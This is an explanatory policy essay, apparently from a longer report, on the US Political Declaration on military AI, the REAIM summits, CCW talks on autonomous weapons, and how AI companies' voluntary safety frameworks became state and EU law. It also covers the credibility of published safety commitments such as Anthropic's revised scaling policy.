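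There is no public evidence that the Declaration has changed how any endorser builds, buys or uses military AI. Endorsers promised to release "appropriate information" about how they implement it, but the text sets no deadline or format. The discussions were private. American officials considered this an advantage because governments could be frank about their difficulties, but it left outsiders with little to check. Kahn wrote in January 2024 that the endorsers still needed a way to measure progress.

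Without the Declaration, NATO members would still have had their principles, and the Dutch and South Korean governments would still have held the REAIM summits. The Declaration is more likely to have influenced governments that had no policy on military AI. Malawi and Liberia, for example, might not have made written promises about testing military AI in 2023 if nobody had asked them to. But they had few such systems to test, so their promises are weak evidence of how the Declaration would affect a well-armed state.

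### Practical steps or a substitute for a treaty?

Supporters value the Declaration because governments can act on it now. A defence ministry doesn't need a treaty to train its staff or test its software, and it has its own reasons to do both. Kahn calls the Declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure for military AI that states have agreed on. It covers military AI in general, while the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deal only with autonomous weapons. Other military AI, such as a faulty intelligence program, could also start a crisis.

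Campaigners for a treaty see the Declaration as a way to avoid binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranks its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The text bans no weapons, not even those that select people as targets without meaningful human control. The campaign also pointed out that the United States had gone further in a proposal to the UN talks with five allies, where it accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder, calling the Declaration a positive signal but an insufficient response to the danger.

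The campaigners' criticism of the content is fair, but their fear that the Declaration would draw governments away from a treaty has not come true. Austria led one of the Declaration's working groups while sponsoring the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 members of the CCW said they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument, although they didn't say whether it should be binding. At least 18 of them had endorsed the Declaration. The Declaration is also explicitly "without prejudice" to talks in other forums, and its endorsers seem to have treated it that way. The United States opposed a binding treaty before, during and after its campaign for the Declaration, so the Declaration can hardly explain that opposition.

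Chinese officials and commentators are more concerned with who gains from the rules. At the 2026 REAIM summit, Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, urged countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and preserve strategic balance, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and review it every year leaves the United States room to adjust its rules on human oversight.

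Both remarks reflect a wider objection that responsible-use rules favour countries that moved early. A military that already has test ranges, specialist lawyers and a decade of practice can meet the Declaration's standards at little extra cost. It can also describe its own weapons as responsible while a latecomer is still learning how to test. The objection has some force, since the American drafters started from procedures that the Pentagon already used. But the measures are so undemanding that any government, including China's, could claim to meet them, so early movers gain little advantage from them.

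### The 2026 summit in Spain

The United States did not lead the next attempt at a shared text. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed *Pathways to Action* on 5 February 2026, and ten more joined later. The United States and China did not endorse it, and Horowitz and Kahn report that both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

The American absence also affected other countries' decisions. In the Reuters report carried by Dawn, several people at the summit said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that governments find it hard to commit to principles that a great power might later oppose. If so, some governments withheld their signatures more out of caution towards Washington than because of doubts about the text.

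The REAIM document is in some ways more specific than the American Declaration. It asks governments to carry out risk assessments before deployment, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and consider appointing an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also says software that advises commanders should support human judgment, not replace it. But it "invites" states to do these things, and often only to "consider" or "encourage" them, while the Declaration's endorsers at least say they "will" implement its measures.

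The 45 endorsements do little for restraint, since the largest military powers stayed out, but they kept the discussion of procedures going.

### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

Many governments in the CCW talks now favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restricting the rest, but they disagree about which weapons belong in each group. Some states, including the United States, have argued that the law of war already supplies the rules, while UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

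States disagree even on the definition. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on limiting the talks to "lethal" weapons. Most other states wanted to drop the word, because a weapon that only wounds people or destroys buildings can raise the same problems.

The negotiators came closer to agreement on the human role. The chair's draft combined the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states supported in 2025. But the United States did not accept that such control and judgment are themselves legal requirements, and called them useful guidance on how to obey the law. India and Israel also had reservations about the phrase.

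The review conference of November 2026 agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes a little further than the expert group's previous mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". But the members did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and any one of them can still block even a non-binding text.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with land mines and cluster munitions. They would avoid the veto, but the states that build the most advanced weapons might not join them. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, partly because they were waiting to see what happened in 2026. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait two more years.

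### What a first mover loses by stepping back

By changing course, the Trump administration no longer has to explain to 57 other governments how its plans for military AI fit the Declaration, and it can object to new texts it considers burdensome. If the Declaration mainly committed allies to what they were already doing, giving up the leadership may seem like a small loss.

The United States does lose influence over the wording of later texts. In 2023 other governments negotiated over an American draft, and American officials chose to lead the group working on tests and safeguards. The Netherlands and South Korea now sponsor the main UN resolution on military AI, and Spain hosted the latest REAIM summit. Their texts may still contain American phrases, but American officials have less say in how those phrases change or what others take them to require.

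Stepping back may also make military cooperation harder. Depp recommended that Washington recruit countries such as the Philippines, where it hoped to base autonomous systems, because a host government might refuse to work with systems it considers unsafe. Regular meetings let American officials explain how they test such systems before a dispute arose. Smaller countries also had a reason to take part, since they could get practical help from an experienced military.

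The Declaration depended on this continuing work more than the American pledge on anti-satellite tests did, because governments can keep that pledge without further meetings. A government that has promised "appropriate" testing under the Declaration, however, needs someone to show it what good testing looks like, especially if it has no test range of its own. Horowitz and Kahn propose that middle powers take over this assistance through REAIM. If they do, governments new to military AI may learn their procedures from Dutch, South Korean or Spanish officials, and the Pentagon will have less influence over what those governments regard as normal.

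## From company safety frameworks to law

The governments that endorsed the Political Declaration made promises that no court can enforce. AI companies' safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises, in 2023. Within three years, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union had added a similar requirement to its rules. The companies' example may have led to these laws, or the same experts may have advised both companies and lawmakers.

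### The first frameworks

A developer can't know before training how capable a model will be, so a fixed list of precautions might be needlessly strict for one model and far too weak for the next. In 2023 METR came up with the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer publicly promises to put certain protections in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic piloted the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

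The Seoul summit took place days later. Companies that signed the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish frameworks and to withhold a model if they couldn't reduce its risks to an acceptable level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and ranks the Seoul commitments among the least demanding. It suggests that companies probably negotiated the commitments in the weeks before the summit.

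### What a framework contains

A developer's safety framework first sets a capability threshold, the ability that would call for stronger protection. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as METR reproduces it, sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

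The developer then runs evaluations, which are tests meant to show whether the model has reached the threshold. Testers can't ask amateurs to build a real weapon, so they measure substitutes. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much it helped novices and questions about laboratory biology.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some results from such tests can help to show that a model hasn't reached the threshold for a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilful user would bring out, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

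If the model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for two kinds of safeguard. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. The other limits what users can get from the model, for example by blocking dangerous requests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of threshold. The safeguards must be in place before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development for one that reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

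Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company may consult outside experts, but it makes the decision itself. The framework also needs a procedure for changing the rules. OpenAI promises to reassess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, present important changes to a board committee, and publish an explanation within 30 days of making them.

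METR divides safety frameworks into nine elements and checked twelve companies' documents for each. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven promised to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all nine elements, so the number of companies with a framework overstates how widely its elements have been adopted.

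### South Korea and China

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two of its companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the commitments. Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, and sets conditions for holding back a model. But METR lists no capability thresholds in it, so it lacks the central feature of this kind of document. Samsung was not among the twelve companies with a framework at the end of 2025.

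South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks and report to the science ministry. These requirements resemble the companies' frameworks, but regulators in many industries require risk assessments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that lawmakers borrowed from the companies.

No Chinese company was among METR's twelve either, although Zhipu AI signed at Seoul. The closest Chinese counterpart is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The Seoul commitments also use "intolerable", which suggests some influence, but the Chinese framework is not a law.

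### How the threshold changed

The capability threshold changed at each step from company policy to statute.

| Text | What the threshold describes | Who sets it | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | A dangerous ability | Anthropic | Anthropic applies stronger safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A level of severe risk that would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards | Each company | The company reduces the risk or withholds the model |
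| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, to which companies may add other measures | Each company | The company must justify to regulators why the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" | Each company | The company follows its own framework |

Anthropic's threshold describes what a model can do, so testers can look for that ability directly. The Seoul threshold is based on risk, which also depends on the safeguards and on who can use the model. A company with a dangerous model can therefore stay below the Seoul threshold if its safeguards are strong. A risk threshold suits companies with very different products, but it makes it less clear what an outside tester should look for.

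The EU's code returned to capabilities as the basis for its tiers. Companies already used tiers, but the code made them stricter by requiring them to be measurable. Microsoft had chosen qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science was young.

SB 53 requires much less precision. A framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves the threshold to the company. One developer might set its threshold at a model that can help a science graduate make a known pathogen, while another might set it at a model that can design a new pathogen with no human help. The second developer could release a model that the first would hold back, and both could comply with the law.

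### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these broad duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show regulators in some other way that it complies.

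The American laws grew out of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered companies that rent out computing power as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026.

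METR compared the four sets of rules in July 2026.

| Rules | Start | What the company publishes | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | A summary of its framework, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Regulators receive the framework and a report on each model; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Its framework and a report on each new model | No compulsory audit |
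| RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | No compulsory audit |
| SB 315 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted report | A yearly independent audit |

The Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. It could reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, but not that the test itself was useless.

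The American laws make more of the framework public, while the European rules give regulators more to examine. The European rules also cover more models. Their main threshold is a total of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training, whereas the American laws start at 10²⁶. In May 2026, according to estimates that CSIS used, three models exceeded the American threshold and about fifteen more exceeded only the European one.

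### OpenAI's document for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a voluntary policy can become a compliance document. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of a separate framework that OpenAI must share with regulators in Europe. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible in the EU.

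OpenAI carried over some thresholds from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The second tier for CBRN risks repeats the "High" threshold, which is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The third tier repeats the "Critical" threshold. SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, so thresholds that OpenAI wrote for itself now have legal force.

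The match is looser for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI lists this among the serious risks it has identified, but calls its approach "exploratory" and describes no tiers. It argues that monitoring a released model works better than testing it beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use the model over time, but it's hard to see how this approach meets the EU code's requirement for measurable tiers.

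OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents lets the company change its own methods without rewriting the legal document each time. This separation may also leave the more ambitious promises outside the document that California can enforce.

### Evidence that companies influenced the laws

The frameworks easily pass the test of order, since Anthropic's policy came before all these laws. They also do fairly well on the wording test, because the laws kept an unusual feature. The American laws require each developer to write, publish and obey its own limits, much as METR proposed in 2023, whereas safety regulators often set the limits themselves. This doesn't prove copying, since food-safety regulators have long made firms write their own hazard plans. But the statutes also use the companies' vocabulary of frameworks, thresholds and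 frontier models.

There is direct evidence of a route from METR to companies and from companies to legislators. OpenAI states that its approach draws on METR's proposal. For the second step, CSIS points to a transparency framework that Anthropic published in 2025 as a recommendation that lawmakers could adopt at state, federal or international level. Other companies had mostly published policies for their own use.

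Anthropic also took part in the drafting. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a long statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei recalls spending weeks on SB 1047, sketching alternative structures for the bill and writing most of a letter proposing amendments. For SB 53, Anthropic prepared a stronger draft that became one of the sources for the bill. Amodei says the bill's authors then weakened it so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the side that wanted a stronger bill, but his account shows that company staff took ideas directly to legislators.

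CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, which fits this account. Existing practice may have helped the modest bills because companies could hardly call a duty unworkable when they already claimed to perform it. But the same pattern would have appeared whether legislators admired the companies' frameworks or gave in to lobbying. Amodei's story about keeping a second company neutral suggests that lobbying explains at least part of the pattern.

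### Other explanations

CSIS describes the process as "coevolution" rather than simple copying. The same small group of people worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began leading the group that drafted the EU code's measures on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and some had the same funders.

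President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was also an older common source. It set out principles for frontier AI, and most of the state bills took their computing threshold from it. Anthropic's framework was only a month old when the order was issued. The EU's negotiators were working on their rules for general-purpose models at about the same time, so company frameworks probably had little influence on the basic duties in the AI Act. The companies had more opportunity to influence the detailed code that followed. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between that code and the companies' policies.

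Regulators also went further than most companies had. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, which most of the frameworks in METR's comparison did not. Google DeepMind's framework covered it by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI then included manipulation in the document it wrote to comply with the code, so in this case the regulator influenced the company. The laws also set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, unlike the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's transparency proposal.

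The frameworks have spread more widely than the Pentagon's weapons directive, from a few companies to legislatures on two continents and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. However, CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process.

Legislators made language from the companies' safety frameworks binding, but that doesn't show that developers test their models better. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. California's law took effect only in 2026 and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so there is little evidence yet of what the laws have changed.

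Without the frameworks, Europe would still have regulated frontier models, and California would probably have passed something after the fight over SB 1047. But the duty for companies to publish and follow their own frameworks would have been less likely to appear in the same form. The design of this duty seems to have come from the companies and METR, and the size threshold for the models covered seems to have come from Biden's executive order. Lobbying seems to explain much of why the American laws were not stricter.

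### Do companies fix the law at a level they already meet?

If industry practice becomes the template for a law, companies can publish a standard they already meet and then support a statute that requires little else. They gain the legitimacy of regulation while changing little about what they do. Legislators may also think they have dealt with the problem, which makes a second law harder to pass.

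The history of the RAISE Act supports this charge. Early versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and forbidden companies to release models that posed too great a risk. New York dropped all three from the final text, which ended up close to California's SB 53. That bill had gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and lost it before passage. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the milder law became the benchmark and the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. Schelling's focal points have this drawback, because an obvious point of agreement can also weaken stronger proposals.

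A rule based on existing practice may also leave the hardest decision, whether to release a model, to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The restriction was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have released the model.

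Amodei replies that a weak law can be a starting point. He says Anthropic made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning, and that the company later promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, as well as the Illinois law. Illinois is his best evidence, because its legislators started from much the same template as California's and added the yearly audit that California had dropped. Massachusetts is a less convincing example, because CSIS ranks the Massachusetts bill it examined among the lightest.

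A legal minimum has some value even where companies already meet it, because they could otherwise drop their voluntary policies at any time. It also applies to competitors that never wrote such policies, so a careful company has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. But this argument depends on lawmakers being free to raise the minimum, and a federal law could take that freedom away from the states.

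### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

Companies have begun asking Congress to build on the state laws. In a June 2026 proposal, OpenAI said the recent state laws should become the foundation of a federal framework that could evolve with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the proposal as "reverse federalism" because it would turn state laws into national ones. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. An earlier draft used the same core duties as the state laws and would have suspended state rules on AI development for three years.

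Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and "quietly pitched" it to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The bill translated the company's published Advanced AI Framework into legislative language, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

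The draft would have gone further than SB 53 in some ways. Independent evaluators would have to check developers' models and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could also block a model, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes narrow conditions for doing so. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal court. The thresholds for harm mirror California's, so the government's power to intervene would have depended on the same figures as developers' duty to plan for risks.

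Critics objected most to the parts that would be hard to change later. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would also override those three laws, but Anthropic's draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and developers could have chosen and paid them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Only Congress could have raised the standard, and it is slow compared with a field where models change several times a year.

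Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research. Amodei also defends the use of courts, arguing that an agency that can block any model at will may become lax because nobody makes it explain its decisions, while one that must justify itself to a judge has to investigate carefully. This is plausible when officials have months to decide, but less persuasive when the danger must be imminent, as the draft requires. Hashim also notes that the court would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, but not the harm that releasing it might do.

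The company conceded some of the criticism within days. Cimino said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", that Anthropic would revise it, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for, and concluded that Anthropic seemed content with an unacceptable compromise. If a company known for its concern about safety offers a weak text, other companies can treat it as the most that anyone should ask for. In the December statement that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes, said he hadn't read the draft, and agreed that it overrode too much state law. He maintained that it was one piece of a longer process and that Anthropic had never meant it as a complete proposal.

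Anthropic had published the framework behind the bill months earlier, but the backlash came when outsiders saw how its general ideas would work as law. Because the company had circulated the legal text privately, critics had no chance to find the problems before lawmakers began to use it.

In June, Amodei wrote that earlier measures were "not enough", and in November he proposed principles for stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He now says that Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to what employees have, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. A bill consistent with that aim would have to leave laws such as SB 315 in force, or at least let a federal agency tighten the rules without waiting for Congress.

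## Making a published commitment believable

When Amodei promised in November 2026 that Anthropic would support stronger laws, the company gave up nothing by making the promise. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), the political scientist Kai Quek describes the same problem between states. A government can't credibly reveal its private information or intentions if others know it has reason to misrepresent them, and the result can be war.

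A navy can publish even a detailed safety procedure without intending to follow it. In the stag hunt between two navies, restraint is the better choice only if a navy puts the probability that its rival will also test thoroughly above 0.75. Suppose one navy starts at 0.6, and its rival then publishes a testing procedure. Every navy that intends to test thoroughly would publish one, but so would a share *q* of the navies that don't. By Bayes' rule, the first navy's probability should now be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*). If all insincere navies would publish, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.6. If half of them would, it reaches exactly 0.75, so publication makes restraint the better choice only if fewer than half would.

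A publisher who wants to be believed has to do something that an insincere one would avoid. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any AI company because it brings customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. Writing a policy costs 1, so careful and careless companies both write one. Admitting inspectors costs 4 for a company whose safeguards work and 15 for a company that has to build them first. Only the careful company admits inspectors, and doing so still costs it 4.

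### Four kinds of costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They use Quek's four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears a cost and whether it can avoid or recover that cost.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
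|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A company publicly commits to testing its models |
| Sunk costs | At once, with no way to recover the money | A government builds facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later, in a series of payments | A data centre keeps accounting for how it uses its AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later actions can offset the cost | A company invests in models that people can interpret more easily |

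A frontier safety framework is mostly a promise about what the company will do, so it is believable only if somebody would notice a broken promise and penalize the company. A test facility costs money whether or not anyone is watching, but its owner could still ignore the results. CSET also warns that transparency, privacy and security can be in tension, and that signals can confuse some audiences.

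The report became part of a dispute at OpenAI because Toner sat on the company's board. It said that researchers had welcomed the document on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4, but that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the document and pushed competitors to hurry. It contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. By waiting, Anthropic had given up an early commercial lead, which made its concern for safety easier to believe.

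In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner about the paper. Altman told colleagues it was harmful while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic analysis, and later accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. The paper was probably a contributing cause at most, since Toner has said that directors were already discussing Altman's removal, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

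### Do companies do what they publish?

Outsiders can punish a broken promise only if they can detect it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. The scores were based only on what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. For the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may protect its weights well without disclosing it, but it has then given outsiders no reason to believe its promise.

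In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice found across the twelve frameworks would score only 52 per cent. The frameworks did especially badly on specifying which capabilities would make the company pause development, so many of the halting conditions that METR had counted were probably too vague for this stricter test. The study assessed only the texts, so it can't show whether companies follow them.

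Outsiders learn of some breaches only because the company reports them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several lapses, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Admitting small faults is a weak signal of honesty, since it does the company little harm, but no outsider could have discovered the three-day delay.

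### What auditors could add

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts with secure access to confidential information should verify what developers say about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

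Publication alone can't assure others that a company is keeping its commitments, because some of the evidence is dangerous to release. A full account of how a company protects its model weights, for example, would help a thief. An auditor can read that account and publish only a conclusion. Auditing also makes a commitment harder to fake, because a careless company would have to fix its safeguards or deceive people who can inspect them.

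How much an audit adds to a commitment's credibility depends on who chooses the auditor and what triggers the audit. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises an outside review of its Risk Reports, the public assessments of its models that it issues every three to six months. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details.

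But the review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, and said in February 2026 that no model was yet capable enough to require a review.

Two later changes made the arrangement more independent. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, request reviews and approve the reviewers. By November, Amodei reported that outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees had begun work. Such evaluators could check promises about internal research that readers of a published report could not verify.

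### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 limited Anthropic's freedom to train more powerful models. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment. In October 2024 Anthropic restated it as a promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

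Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this promise with two lists. One contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it will grade itself on but describes as "not hard commitments".

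The new policy still promises a delay in some circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
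| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. The old policy mattered most in that situation, because the company would have lost its position by stopping.

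Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company wanted more flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Tying oneself to the mast is almost exactly the signal that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe.

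In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND says that meeting its highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

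Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by setting easy requirements for its future models. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. That is a fair defence of changing the text openly, but it doesn't explain why the company had to drop the general promise to pause, which did not depend on any particular definition of adequate safeguards.

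### The critics' reply

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, reports that some now consider companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This objection is especially damaging because Anthropic published its policy partly to influence others, and competitors that copied the promise in 2023 can now use Anthropic's reasons to abandon it.

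The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it had amended a footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. Both changes may have been sensible, but each loosened a rule just as it was about to become more demanding.

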